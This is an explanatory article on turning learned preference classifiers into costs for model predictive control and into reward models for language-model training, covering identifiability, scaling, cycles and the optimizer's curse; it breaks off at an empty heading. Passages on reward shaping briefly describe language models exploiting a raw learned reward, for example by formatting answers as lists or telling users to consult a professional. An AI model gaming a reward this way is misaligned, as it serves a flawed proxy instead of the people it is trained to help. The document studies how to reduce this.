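# Using a learned preference classifier as the cost a planner minimises

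## How does a preference classifier become a planning cost?

A preference classifier is a model that takes two options, such as two robot motions or two answers to a question, and gives the probability that a person would prefer the first. Many of these classifiers contain a simpler function that scores each option separately, and the probability depends only on the difference between the two scores. An engineer can extract this function and give it to a planner, which is any procedure that searches for an option with a good score. The planner uses the score as a learned cost, written σ, and tries to minimise it.

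Control engineers use the method when they cannot write a cost by hand, and developers of language models use a similar method to train models towards answers that people like. Lower is better for a cost, but papers on language models mostly use a reward, which is a cost with its sign reversed. The true preference is the judgement that the classifier should imitate, and it comes from a person or, in many experiments, from a formula that stands in for one. Engineers also call σ a surrogate, meaning a learned function that they optimise in place of one that is unknown or hard to evaluate. A good classifier may still make a poor cost, because the comparisons behind it cover a limited set of options and the planner can search far outside that set.

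### The cost that the engineer cannot write

In *Learning the MPC objective function from human preferences*, Krupa, El Hasnaouy and colleagues (2025) worked out the method for model predictive control (MPC), a common way of running machines and industrial processes within fixed limits. An MPC controller contains a model of the system, x(t+1) = f(x(t), u(t)), where x is the state (such as positions and speeds) and u is the input (such as forces). At every time step, the controller searches for the sequence of the next N inputs that minimises some cost while keeping states and inputs within their limits. It applies only the first input, measures the resulting state, and searches again.

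Much then depends on the cost. El Hasnaouy, Krupa and colleagues (2026), in *Active Learning MPC Objective Functions from Preferences*, a follow-up by the same group, give the classical form:

‖x_N‖²_P + Σ (‖x_i‖²_Q + ‖u_i‖²_R), summed over i = 0, …, N − 1

Here ‖x‖²_Q is a weighted sum of the squares and products of the entries of x, with the weights in the matrix Q. Large weights in Q penalise distance from the target, large weights in R penalise effort, and P adds a penalty that depends on where the plan ends. The engineer has to choose these weights. Krupa and colleagues use a small test system, three objects joined by springs with a force on each of the outer two, but Q and R still contain 24 free numbers in total.

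El Hasnaouy and colleagues point out that a controller's tuning parameters often have no direct relation to how the system behaves in operation, because the controller keeps replanning. Automatic tuning methods, such as Bayesian optimisation and reinforcement learning, need an explicit measure of how well a run went. A plant operator may have no such measure but still be able to tell which of two recorded runs is better.

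### From comparisons to a score

The training data are pairs of trajectories. A trajectory is a finite record of states, inputs and outputs that obeys the system's dynamics. The operator labels each pair with p, which is 1 if they prefer the first trajectory and 0 otherwise. Krupa and colleagues assume that these labels come from a fixed preference function Π. Nobody can write Π down, and the operator may apply it unknowingly, but anyone can query it by showing the operator two trajectories.

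The follow-up paper also requires both trajectories in a pair to start from the same state. Otherwise, one trajectory could be the best possible recovery from a disturbance while the other starts at the target and never moves. Anyone would prefer the second, so the label would give no information about the quality of the recovery. The 2025 experiments drew their pairs at random from 50 trajectories with random starting states, so some of those labels probably reflected a favourable starting state as much as good control.

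The classifier turns two scores into a probability with the logistic function. For trajectories A and B,

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(σ(A) − σ(B)))

If the two costs are equal, the probability that the person prefers A is 0.5. It rises to 0.73 if A's cost is lower by 1, and to 0.95 if it is lower by 3. This formula is the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry presented in 1952 as a way of ranking items from paired comparisons. The model is usually written by giving each item i a positive strength p_i, so that item i beats item j with probability p_i / (p_i + p_j). Setting each strength to exp(−σ) and dividing the numerator and denominator by p_i gives the logistic formula. Chess ratings use the same idea. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) compares the gap between two learned scores to the gap in Elo points between two players, which estimates the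 chance that one beats the other.

Krupa and colleagues arrive at the formula through logistic regression and interpret it a little differently. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a probability of 0.7 means that the person would choose A in about seven out of ten comparisons. Krupa and colleagues' Π always gives the same answer for the same pair, so 0.7 can only be the classifier's confidence in that answer.

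Training adjusts the parameters of σ, collectively θ, to fit the labels. The measure of misfit for one pair is the cross-entropy loss,

L = −p log P − (1 − p) log(1 − P)

which is close to zero when the classifier gave a high probability to the person's actual choice and grows without limit as that probability approaches zero. The training problem is to minimise the average loss over all pairs plus a penalty ρ‖θ‖² on the size of the parameters (the L2 penalty). The penalty has a job to do even when the fit is perfect. If σ already puts every training pair in the right order, doubling σ pushes every probability closer to 0 or 1 and lowers the loss further, so with nothing to hold them the weights could grow for ever. In the experiments ρ is tiny, 10⁻⁶, and standard optimisers solve the problem.

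In a made-up example, a cart must get from position 1 to position 0 in two moves, each of which is added to its position. Trajectory A moves by −0.8 and then −0.2, passing through positions 1, 0.2 and 0. Trajectory B moves by −0.5 twice, passing through 1, 0.5 and 0. Let σ be q times the sum of the first two squared positions plus r times the sum of the squared moves.

| | q = 10, r = 1 | q = 10, r = 20 |
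|---|---|---|
| σ(A): squared positions 1.04, squared moves 0.68 | 11.08 | 24.0 |
| σ(B): squared positions 1.25, squared moves 0.50 | 13.00 | 22.5 |
| P(A over B) | 0.87 | 0.18 |
| Loss if the person chose A | 0.14 | 1.70 |
| Loss if the person chose B | 2.06 | 0.20 |

Suppose training begins with the weights in the first column and the person picks B, the gentler motion. The loss is 2.06, and gradient descent lowers q and raises r because A spends less time away from the target than B but uses more force. Once r exceeds q by a sixth, as it does in the second column, the classifier orders the pair correctly.

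### Why each trajectory gets its own score

The planner can minimise σ because the classifier's predicted probability depends on σ(A) − σ(B), so lowering σ(A) raises the chance that A is preferred, whatever B is. If the only goal were to predict preferences, a network could instead read both trajectories together and return one number σ̃(A, B) for the logistic function to convert. Krupa and colleagues describe this as the straightforward approach but reject it because they want to use the result as an objective, and σ̃ doesn't give the planner a cost for a single trajectory. The planner could fix B and look for the A most likely to be preferred to it, but a different B might lead to a different A. It could also look for an A that is preferred to every B, but that requires one search inside another, and such an A may not exist.

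The idea is much older than its use in MPC. Tesauro applied it to backgammon in 1988, in *Connectionist Learning of Expert Preferences by Comparison Training*. He argued that experts do not think in absolute scores and that asking them to score every legal move would take an enormous amount of time, whereas recording the move they chose is easy. But a network that learns from pairs of board positions can be inconsistent in two ways. Its choice of the better board may change when the two boards swap places, and it may rank a above b, b above c, and c above a. Tesauro prevented both problems by splitting the network into two mirror-image halves, each of which reduces one board to a single real number. Because real numbers always have a consistent order, the network's comparisons did too. Each half could also be used on its own to evaluate a position. On the largest and hardest class of test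 positions, the new network matched the expert's move 65% of the time, compared with 58% for an older network trained on scores, and it had about 300 weights instead of 8,000.

Both of Tesauro's worries apply to current models. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes language models that read two answers in sequence and predict which is better. The order of the answers affects the prediction, even when developers randomise it during training. Comparing K answers with one another also takes on the order of K² evaluations, whereas scoring each answer separately takes K. Burges, Shaked and colleagues (2005), in *Learning to Rank using Gradient Descent*, scored web pages one at a time for speed. Their search-engine data had up to 1,000 documents per query, which makes nearly half a million pairs. Their system, RankNet, uses the same logistic function of the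 score difference and cross-entropy loss as the MPC paper.

The construction forces the modelled preferences to be consistent, whether or not the person's are. Burges and colleagues show that the probabilities that A beats B and that B beats C determine the probability that A beats C. If the first two are both 0.6, the third must be about 0.69. No score can represent a person who prefers apples to bananas, bananas to cherries and cherries to apples. Umer, Mohsin and colleagues (2026), in *General Preference Reinforcement Learning*, note that such cycles appear in human judgements. *Modeling cyclicality and intransitivity in paired comparisons data* (2024) splits any set of pairwise preferences into a linear part, which scores can represent, and a cyclic part, which they cannot. The cyclic part may be present even when the person's choices contain no cycle. In that case some σ can still reproduce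 the order of the options, but it will misstate how strong some of the preferences are.

Zhang and colleagues use a more general model, which gives each answer a vector instead of a number and computes preferences from pairs of vectors. The computation still grows only with K. On cyclic data their model was almost always right, while a Bradley–Terry model did no better than guessing. But a planner cannot minimise a vector. It would have to solve a game instead, looking for a strategy that does well against its strongest opponent, and that problem is harder to pose at every time step of a controller. For control, a single score seems a reasonable choice as long as cycles are rare. The experiments of Krupa and colleagues cannot show whether they are, because both case studies compute the true preference from formulas that cannot produce cycles.

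### What the minimiser satisfies

With θ trained and fixed, the controller solves the following problem at each time step: minimise σ(T) over all trajectories T that

- start from the current state,
- obey the dynamics x_{k+1} = f(x_k, u_k),
- keep every state and input within the limits, and
- end in a chosen set of final states.

Only the objective, the first line of the problem, comes from the comparisons. The limits are not learned, so however wrong σ is, the planner considers only trajectories that respect them according to its model of the system.

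By the definition of a minimum, the solution T* satisfies σ(T*) ≤ σ(T) for every trajectory T that meets the four conditions. Under the logistic formula, the classifier therefore gives T* a probability of at least one half of being preferred to any feasible alternative. No feasible trajectory ranks above T*, though some may tie with it.

This guarantee covers only the classifier's preferences. If the data are rich enough to capture Π and the training succeeded, Krupa and colleagues write, "the hope is" that the person would also prefer T* to any other trajectory, including trajectories that don't appear in the data.

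In the cart example, the planner soon chooses a route outside the data. With q = 10 and r = 20, the lowest-cost two-move route to position 0 is a move of −0.6 followed by one of −0.4, which the person has never seen. Its cost is 22.0, against 22.5 for B, so the classifier puts the chance that the person prefers it to B at 0.62. Perhaps they would, since it is nearly as gentle and gets closer to the target sooner, but the weights were fitted to a single label, which records only that the person preferred B to A.

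Even the guarantee about the classifier holds only if the planner finds the global minimum. With a quadratic σ and linear dynamics, as in the MPC experiments, the problem is convex and a solver can find that minimum. If σ is an ordinary neural network, the cost may have many local minima, and a solver that stops at one has found only the best trajectory among those nearby. Krupa and colleagues mention a compromise, the input-convex neural network, which is more flexible than a quadratic but still has no local minima that aren't global.

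The controller carries out the first step of T* and then computes a new plan, so the trajectory an operator would watch consists of the first steps of many plans and does not necessarily minimise σ. In addition, σ was trained to compare complete runs, recorded under simple controllers with random weights, but the planner uses it to rank predictions, which in a real plant would contain errors.

The controller should also be stable, meaning that it brings the system back to its target and keeps it there. The usual stability proofs for MPC require a cost that grows as the system moves away from the target, and often a suitable condition on the final state of each plan. Comparisons alone do not provide these properties. Krupa and colleagues remark that their controller does not guarantee stability for a general σ, and that the engineer has to ensure it separately for the σ in question. Their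 quadratic costs meet part of the requirement, because a training constraint keeps Q and R positive definite, so any departure from the target has a positive cost. El Hasnaouy and colleagues omit the final-state condition to simplify the presentation, and note that stability is possible without it under certain conditions.

### Earlier costs from preferences

Roboticists were training planning costs on human feedback well before 2025, at first with other kinds of feedback. *Learning Trajectory Preferences for Manipulators via Iterative Improvement* (Jain, Wojcik and colleagues, 2013) asked users to slightly improve a motion that the robot proposed. Users did not have to demonstrate an ideal motion, which is hard to do with an arm that has many joints. The corrections still took time to collect, and *PlanIt* (Jain, Das and colleagues, 2014) collected feedback through a website instead. Visitors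 watched short videos of a robot crossing living rooms and bedrooms where people were watching television or working, and marked stretches of each video as good, neutral or bad. The dataset contained 2,500 trajectories in 122 simulated rooms.

PlanIt learned a cost with 30 parameters from the stretches of trajectory that users marked as bad. The cost is high in places such as the space between a viewer and the screen. A standard path planner then searched for low-cost routes. On a real robot, the planner without the learned cost took the shortest path and blocked a person's view of a football match. PlanIt belongs to this history because its planner minimised a cost learned from people. That cost is not a preference classifier in the sense used here, because users labelled parts of single trajectories and the statistical model is not Bradley–Terry.

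*Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* introduced the pairwise form for short video clips of behaviour, applying the Bradley–Terry formula to the reward summed over each clip. People could also call two clips equally good, which split the label evenly between them, or say they could not compare them. Pairs they could not compare were dropped.

The closest forerunner of the MPC method is *Cost Functions for Robot Motion Style* (2018). Zhou and Dragan wanted a robot arm to carry, place and hand over objects in a happy, sad or hesitant manner. They showed a person pairs of motions, asked which looked more hesitant (or happy, or sad), and modelled the probability that they chose motion A over motion B as exp(−C(A)) / (exp(−C(A)) + exp(−C(B))). Dividing top and bottom by exp(−C(A)) gives the formula that Krupa and colleagues use, and the loss is the same cross-entropy. A trajectory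 optimiser then minimised the learned style cost subject to constraints on the start, the goal and collisions.

Zhou and Dragan used only 15 or 16 labels per style, and viewers rated the results as more expressive than plain motions. Their objective was the learned style cost plus λ times a hand-written term that favours short, smooth paths, so only the manner of the motion had to be learned from the comparisons. In the MPC paper, σ is the entire objective, so more has to be learned from the comparisons. This is a larger difference between the two methods than any in their mathematics.

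Krupa and colleagues recount that earlier work on tuning controllers also used pairwise preferences. Methods such as preferential Bayesian optimisation and GLISp fitted a surrogate to preferences between the outcomes of experiments. Each comparison judges settings of the controller's parameters. The optimiser proposes a new setting, and someone runs the experiment and compares the outcome with an earlier one. A cost defined on trajectories is finer-grained, because the controller can evaluate it on any motion its model predicts, at any moment of operation.

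This construction is now routine in language models. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the canonical reward model as a language model with a small added layer that outputs one number for a whole answer, and *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) still gives the pairwise Bradley–Terry loss as the standard recipe. The search is usually further training, which shifts the model towards high-reward answers and penalises it for moving too far from where it began. The options are texts and the planner is a training run, but the Bradley–Terry loss again depends only on the difference between two scores.

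## What do comparisons reveal about the cost, and what do they leave open?

The training loss depends on the cost σ only through the differences σ(A) − σ(B) for pairs that somebody compared. Any two costs with the same differences on those pairs fit the data equally well, and more comparisons of the same kind cannot distinguish between them. Some of these ambiguities, but not all, change which plan the planner picks.

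### Shifts that cancel

Adding 100 to every score leaves all differences as they were. If both trajectories in each pair start from the same state x₀, as El Hasnaouy and colleagues require, the same holds for any function c of that state:

[σ(A) + c(x₀)] − [σ(B) + c(x₀)] = σ(A) − σ(B)

This freedom does not affect planning. At a given time step, every trajectory the planner considers starts from the current state, so c adds the same amount to all of their costs and does not change which one has the lowest cost. The pairs in the 2025 experiments had different starting states, so those labels did constrain c, but planning does not require that information.

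For language models, the prompt corresponds to the starting state. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) note in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* that adding any function of the prompt to the reward leaves the Bradley–Terry model unchanged. The shift matters only when someone reads a score as an absolute number. If an engineer programs a controller to call the operator whenever σ exceeds 5, whether it calls depends on the arbitrary shift c(x₀).

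Comparisons constrain the costs of single steps even less. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out which rewards remain possible after unlimited data of various kinds. Suppose σ is a sum of step costs in which each step counts γ times as much as the one before, with γ below 1. Take any function Φ of the state that has the same value at all starting states, and add γΦ(x_{k+1}) − Φ(x_k) to the cost of step k. Over an endless run the additions cancel except for −Φ(x₀), which is a constant, so comparisons of whole runs cannot detect Φ. But if a planner looks only n steps ahead, its total also includes γⁿΦ(x_n), which depends on where the plan ends. An engineer who trains σ on long runs and then shortens the planner's horizon to save computation could therefore get different plans from two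 costs that fit the labels equally well. Krupa and colleagues use the same horizon for training and planning. Comparing fragments of every length, down to single steps, would also remove this ambiguity.

### The scale of the cost

Suppose a person has their own cost v and makes mistakes, choosing A over B with probability 1 / (1 + exp((v(A) − v(B))/s)), where s measures how erratic they are. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) derives the Bradley–Terry model in this form, as a gap in quality divided by a noise scale. Training can recover only the ratio v/s. If A's cost is lower by 1, a judge with s = 1 picks A 73% of the time and a judge with s = 2 picks it 62% of the time. The σ learned from the second judge is half the size of the σ learned from the first, even though both judges have the same values.

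If the judge never makes mistakes, no finite scale for the cost minimises the loss. In the cart example with q = 10 and r = 20, doubling both weights cuts the loss from 0.20 to 0.05, and multiplying them by ten cuts it to 0.0000003. The gradient also shrinks as the classifier becomes confident, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) points out, so training slows down without reaching a minimum.

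The L2 penalty then sets the scale. In the simplest case, with one pair and one parameter k equal to the gap between the two scores, training minimises log(1 + exp(−k)) + ρk². The best k is about 10.7 with the ρ of 10⁻⁶ that Krupa and colleagues used, and about 6.6 with the 10⁻⁴ that El Hasnaouy and colleagues used. The label is the same in both cases, so the difference comes from ρ, not from the person. Krupa and colleagues also required one parameter of Q to be at least 1, partly to limit the freedom in scaling.

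The scale of σ doesn't matter while σ is the whole objective, because doubling a cost doesn't move its minimum, but it does matter once the engineer adds a second term. Suppose plan A has a learned cost of 1 and uses 3 units of energy, while plan B has a learned cost of 2 and uses 1.5. The planner minimises the sum, so it picks B, whose total is 3.5 against 4 for A. Doubling σ changes none of its rankings, but the totals become 5 for A and 5.5 for B, and the planner picks A. A weight on the energy term is therefore meaningless until the units of σ are fixed. The same is true of λ, which Zhou and Dragan used to weight smoothness against style.

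One remedy is to normalise the learned score. Bemporad and Piga (2019), in *Active preference learning based on radial basis functions*, fit a surrogate to a person's preferences and choose each new trial by minimising the surrogate minus a bonus for unexplored settings. They first divide the surrogate by its range over the settings tried so far, which makes the weight on the bonus easier to choose. Jacobson, Xie and Frazier (2026), in *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N*, faced the problem when they wanted to penalise a language model for the time it takes to produce extra answers. They write that it is unclear what subtracting a time penalty from a raw reward would mean. They replace each reward with the share of the model's own answers to that prompt that would score lower, and can then keep the same penalty rate for time across tasks.

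In language-model training, the second term is usually a penalty for moving away from the original model. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) recounts an argument about direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. According to this argument, when people almost always agree on which answer is better, DPO fits the preferences at the expense of the penalty. This is the same runaway-scale problem, since no fixed penalty can balance the implied reward gap if that gap can grow without limit.

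### Order without amounts

Error-free labels show only which option is better, not by how much. Squaring a positive cost, or applying any other increasing function to it, leaves every label correct. The planner also chooses the same plan, provided it can predict each plan's outcome with certainty.

When outcomes are uncertain, squaring the cost can change which plan the planner chooses. Suppose one plan leads to a cost of 2 for certain, and another leads to 0 or 3.5 with equal chance. The gamble has an average cost of 1.75, so a planner that minimises the average chooses it. After squaring, the certain plan has a cost of 4 and the gamble has an average cost of (0 + 12.25)/2 = 6.125, so the planner chooses the certain plan. Both costs rank the three outcomes in the same order, so a person's comparisons of those outcomes can't show which cost is right, however many comparisons they make.

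Skalse and colleagues show that if people make mistakes in the way the Bradley–Terry model assumes, the difference in cost between two options can be recovered from how often people choose each one. Noisy comparisons therefore contain more information than perfect ones. This result requires unlimited data and noise that matches the model exactly. If people make mistakes because they are tired, or because one video is longer than the other, the frequencies measure something other than the difference in cost. For planning in a fixed environment, most of the data sources they studied are good enough to find the best behaviour. Noiseless comparisons are an exception, because knowing only the order of the options is not enough when outcomes are random.

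An engineer could instead ask people about risk directly, by having them choose between one trajectory for certain and a coin toss between two others. Consistent answers to enough such questions determine the cost of each trajectory up to a shift and a positive scale factor, a result that goes back to von Neumann and Morgenstern. Neither the shift nor the scale factor changes which plan has the lowest average cost.

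In the MPC experiments, the engineer's choice of a quadratic form mostly determines the shape of the cost. The square of a quadratic cost is not quadratic, so that choice rules it out whatever the labels are. The planner's model is also deterministic, so the risk problem does not arise unless someone adds disturbances.

Language models face a version of the problem even when each answer is certain, because the prompts vary. Suppose one model gives better medical answers and another writes better poems. Comparisons within each prompt show which model is better at each task, but choosing between the models depends on how much better. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) proves that no algorithm using only such comparisons can always select the most preferred model from those available. The theorem is about yes-or-no labels, and choice frequencies could in principle get around it, but that would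 again depend on trusting the model of people's mistakes. *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* (2025) assumes the learner can request unlimited, error-free comparisons at any time, so any remaining shortfall must come from the comparisons themselves.

### Options that nobody compared

The most damaging ambiguity concerns options outside the data. Suppose an option is a single number d, the signed distance from a target at 0, and the person always prefers to be closer. If all the recorded options lie above 0, the costs σ = d and σ = |d| give every recorded option the same score. They therefore have the same loss on every pair, and more pairs from that range cannot separate them. If a planner may choose any d from −1 to 1, it will choose −1 when minimising σ = d, which is as far from the target as it can get, and 0 when minimising σ = |d|.

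Comparing just one option below 0 with one above it would help a great deal in distinguishing the cost d from |d|. If the options are −0.5 and 0.1, the person has a 65% chance of preferring −0.5 under d, but a 40% chance under |d|. However, someone has to think of showing the person an option below 0.

The engineer can also rule out the bad cost in advance. A quadratic cost qd² with positive q ranks the recorded options correctly and has its minimum at 0, so a planner that used it would find the target. Krupa and colleagues build in this kind of knowledge by making Q and R positive definite, so their experiments do not test whether comparisons alone would have located the target. The comparisons did not determine other features of the cost. The true Q and R were diagonal, but the learned matrices typically had large off-diagonal entries. Even so, the controller trained on 1,000 comparisons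 had an average true cost only 1.3% above that of a controller that used the true matrices, so the unidentified part of the cost evidently mattered little for the motions it chose.

Even with unlimited data, comparisons do not determine the cost of any step that the system cannot reach. This is harmless in the same environment, because the planner cannot reach those steps either, but it becomes a problem when an engineer trains σ in one environment, such as a simulator, and uses it in another. Skalse and colleagues observe that if the reachable states differ greatly between the two, there can be no guarantee, and the learned values depend mostly on the learning algorithm's inductive bias. Real datasets, such as the 50 trajectories behind the MPC comparisons, cover much less than the system can reach.

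### Minimising the chance of losing

Since the classifier gives probabilities, the planner could use one as its objective. Pick a reference trajectory with score σ_ref and minimise the probability that the plan T loses to it:

P(T loses) = 1 / (1 + exp(σ_ref − σ(T)))

This probability rises whenever σ(T) rises, so without risk the best plan is the same. The change also doesn't fix poor coverage. With σ = d, the planner still goes to −1.

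The probability removes arbitrary shifts and stays between 0 and 1 however extreme σ becomes. Its slope with respect to σ(T) is P(1 − P), which is 0.25 when the plan and the reference are equally good. The slope falls to 0.045 when the plan is ahead by 3, and to 0.0025 when it is ahead by 6. A gradient-based planner then has little gradient to follow, which is useful if very low scores tend to be errors. But the slope also vanishes for plans that are much worse than the reference, where the planner most needs a gradient. In MPC, the problem is also generally no longer convex, even with a quadratic σ. Minimising −log P(T wins) avoids both problems, because it equals log(1 + exp(σ(T) − σ_ref)), which is convex whenever σ is and has a slope close to 1 for bad plans.

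Under risk, the reference can change which plan the planner chooses. In the earlier example, one plan has a sure cost of 2 and the other has an even chance of costing 0 or 3.5. Against a reference with a cost of 2, the sure plan loses with probability 0.50 and the gamble with probability 0.47, so the planner chooses the gamble. Against a reference with a cost of 3.5, the probabilities are 0.18 and 0.26, so it chooses the sure plan.

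Language-model researchers have tested both objectives, with rewards instead of costs. Wang and colleagues used the logarithm of the probability of beating a reference answer. In their example, two answers beat the reference with probabilities of 0.99 and 0.999, a difference few people would notice. Training on raw rewards increases the likelihood of the second answer relative to the first by a factor of ten, while training on the log-probability increases it by a factor of only 1.01. In their experiments, the transformed reward led to higher win rates than the raw one at every distance from the original model. It also reduced two ways of exploiting the raw reward, formatting answers as lists and telling people to consult a professional.

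They then tested the two parts of the transformation separately. Subtracting the reference score alone changed nothing, as expected, since it only shifts the reward. Taking the log-probability without subtracting a reference gave worse results than the raw reward, because the objective then levelled off at an arbitrary point.

The log-probabilities also put two learned rewards into common units. Suppose one answer beats the references for helpfulness and harmlessness with probability 0.9 each, and another with probabilities 0.45 and 0.99. Their raw rewards have the same sum. If the two judgements are independent, the chance of beating the references on both is 0.81 for the first answer and about 0.45 for the second.

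Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, used the probability itself. They trained a model with two billion parameters and had another language model compare its answers with those from before this training, so 50% would mean no change. After one pass through the data, with an adjustment for length, the results were:

| Reward used in training | Win rate |
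|---|---|
| Raw score | 0.1% |
| Log-probability of beating a reference | 47.6% |
| Score rescaled by its running minimum and maximum | 67.0% |
| Probability of beating a reference | 70.8% |

Rescaling did nearly as well as the probability, so the logistic curve is probably not essential. Fu and colleagues also report that their method did little to improve the best model reached during training, and that one of four base models hardly needed it. The method seems to work mainly by keeping a good model from getting worse. This fits the mathematics, since the transformation adds no information about which answers people prefer.

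### Judges who disagree

So far we have assumed that the person has a consistent cost to recover. Section 1 described cycles in one person's preferences, but a group can produce them even if every member is consistent. Suppose three operators rank three motions as X, Y, Z; as Y, Z, X; and as Z, X, Y. Two of the three prefer X to Y, two prefer Y to Z, and two prefer Z to X. The best-fitting Bradley–Terry model gives all three motions the same score and predicts 50% for every pair, but the true split is always 67% to 33%.

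Pooling comparisons from different judges can distort the cost even when the pooled preferences contain no cycle. Suppose one judge prefers A to B by 2 log-odds and B to C by another 2, while a second judge is indifferent among all three. Averaged over the two judges, A beats B 69% of the time and B beats C 69% of the time. A single score per option that fits those two rates would predict that A beats C 83% of the time, but the actual figure is 74%.

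Disagreement between judges is common enough to matter. In the reward-shaping paper, two authors independently labelled the same 200 pairs of answers and agreed on 78%. Bemporad and Piga assume that preferences are transitive, but let the surrogate violate some labels for a penalty, since a human judge may be inconsistent. This treats every contradiction as a mistake, which is reasonable when a single operator gets tired but less reasonable when two operators want different things.

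If no single score fits, the engineer can still ask how often an option wins. González, Dai and colleagues (2017), in *Preferential Bayesian Optimization*, use two such measures. The Copeland score of an option x is the share of all options that x beats with a probability of at least one half. The soft-Copeland score is the average probability that x beats an option x′ drawn evenly from the whole set 𝒳:

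C(x) = (1 / Vol(𝒳)) ∫ P(x over x′) dx′

In practice, C is an average over a sample of M landmark options. With the landmarks fixed, C depends on only one option, so a planner can minimise 1 − C even when the classifier takes both options together as input and contains no σ. This requires M evaluations of the classifier for each candidate plan.

González and colleagues assume that a single hidden cost lies behind the choices, so the option with the highest soft score, or average chance of winning, also has the lowest cost. Without that assumption, the soft score and the Copeland score, which counts wins, can favour different options. Suppose A beats both B and C with probability 0.55, and B beats C with probability 0.95. A has the highest Copeland score because it is more likely than not to win each of its contests, but B has a higher soft score, 0.70 compared with 0.55. Voting theorists would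 call A the Condorcet winner because it beats every other option, whereas González and colleagues give that name to the option with the highest soft score, here B. *KLUCB Approach to Copeland Bandits* (2019) notes that there may be no option that beats every other, and that counting wins is then a simple way to declare a winner.

Some of the methods for language models are scores of the same kind. Fu and colleagues average an answer's probability of beating each of ten reference answers, though they found that one reference was enough. This average is a soft-Copeland score with the original model's answers as landmarks. Jacobson and colleagues use the share of answers that would score lower, which is a Copeland score against the model's own output. It depends only on the order of the answers, so the scale and shape of σ don't affect it.

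In exchange, the engineer has to choose the opponents. If the landmarks are spread evenly over everything a robot arm could do, most will be absurd motions that any sensible plan beats, so good plans will have nearly equal scores. Adding opponents that B beats easily would widen its lead over A without any change in how people compare the two. In the three operators' cycle, each motion wins one contest and loses one, so all three tie under either measure. The planner may then pick any of them, and two of the operators would have preferred the same alternative to whichever it picks.

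## Why does minimising a learned cost select its errors?

Even after good training, σ will be too low for some trajectories and too high for others. A planner looks for the lowest σ, so it tends to choose a trajectory whose cost σ underestimates. This happens even if the errors are random. It can get much worse if the planner can leave the region the comparisons covered or follow the gradient of σ, because it then moves towards the errors instead of finding them by chance.

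### The optimizer's curse

Suppose a planner has 1,000 candidate trajectories. Each has a true cost v and a learned cost σ = v + e, where v and the error e are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Because the errors average zero, σ neither overestimates nor underestimates the true cost overall.

The variances of v and e add, so σ has a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The lowest of 1,000 draws from a standard normal distribution is about −3.24 on average, so the lowest σ is about −3.24 × 1.41 ≈ −4.6. Since v and e have the same distribution, each contributes half of that sum on average, so the chosen trajectory has a true cost of about −2.3 and an error of about −2.3.

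| Candidates | Lowest learned cost | True cost of that trajectory | Lowest true cost available |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | −2.2 | −1.1 | −1.5 |
| 1,000 | −4.6 | −2.3 | −3.2 |
| 1,000,000 | −6.9 | −3.4 | −4.9 |

The planner still does much better than a random choice, whose true cost would average 0, and it keeps improving as it searches more. That improvement depends on the normal distribution's thin tails. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* that errors with heavier tails can make hard optimisation useless or harmful. If the errors are normal but have a standard deviation of 2, the lowest learned cost among 1,000 candidates falls to −7.2, while that candidate's true cost rises to −1.4. An engineer who chose between the two learned costs by their minimums would therefore pick the worse one.

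Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, described this effect for business decisions. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof that needs neither normal nor independent errors. Let T* be the trajectory with the lowest σ and T° the one with the lowest true cost. Then, in terms of costs,

v(T*) − σ(T*) ≥ v(T°) − σ(T*) ≥ v(T°) − σ(T°)

The first inequality holds because no true cost is below v(T°), and the second because no learned cost is below σ(T*). If σ is unbiased, the right-hand side averages to zero, so the disappointment on the left averages to zero or more.

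The expected disappointment depends on how different the options are. Among equally good options, it is 0.85 standard deviations of the error with three options and 1.54 with ten. When one option is clearly better than the rest, it is usually the one chosen and the disappointment is smaller, though the reduction is less than Smith and Winkler first reported. Their *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007) raises the expected disappointment from 0.22 to 0.54 for three options whose true values lie one standard deviation apart, even though the decision-maker picks the best option 73% of the time.

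Errors that all options share cancel in the ranking, so they do no harm. A learned cost has many such errors, since the same parameters score every trajectory. The quadratic σ of Krupa and colleagues has only 24 parameters, so 1,000 similar trajectories give far fewer chances of a favourable error than 1,000 independent draws. The table above probably overstates the problem for a cost like that and is more accurate for a large neural network.

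*The optimizer's curse* (2026), a blog post, describes the curse as an over-optimistic estimate, not a bad decision. In the example, the trajectory with the lowest σ also has the lowest expected true cost. This is no longer guaranteed when σ is more accurate for some trajectories than for others. Suppose plan A has a σ of −2 with an error of about 0.3, and plan B has a σ of −3 with an error of about 1.5. If true costs again have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the expected true cost is −1.8 for A and −0.9 for B, yet the planner picks B. Learned costs are usually most accurate where people compared many options, so minimising σ favours trajectories where they compared few.

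### Leaving the range of the data

The errors need not average zero outside the data. Suppose an operator judges a cart by its speed s, with a true cost of v = −s + 0.1s³. Faster is better up to a speed of about 1.8, after which the added danger outweighs the time saved. If all recorded runs had speeds between 0 and 1, the learned cost σ = −s orders every recorded pair correctly. A planner that can choose speeds up to 5 will choose 5, where σ is −5 but the true cost is +7.5, compared with 0 for leaving the cart parked.

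With the optimizer's curse, extra search produced a smaller improvement than σ predicted. Here, raising the speed limit helps at first and then does serious damage. The true cost is −0.9 with a limit of 1, −1.2 with a limit of 2 and 7.5 with a limit of 5. As with the one-sided distances in Section 2, more error-free comparisons from the recorded range would not help.

A planner can leave the training data without going far. *Conservative Objective Models for Effective Offline Model-Based Optimization* (Trabucco, Kumar and colleagues, 2021) is about problems in which engineers fit a surrogate model to past experiments and use it to search for better proteins, robot bodies or superconducting materials without running new experiments. In many of these problems, the valid designs form a thin slice of the space the optimiser can search. A small step in almost any direction then produces an invalid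 design, and a surrogate trained only on valid designs may well give it an excellent score.

### Following the gradient

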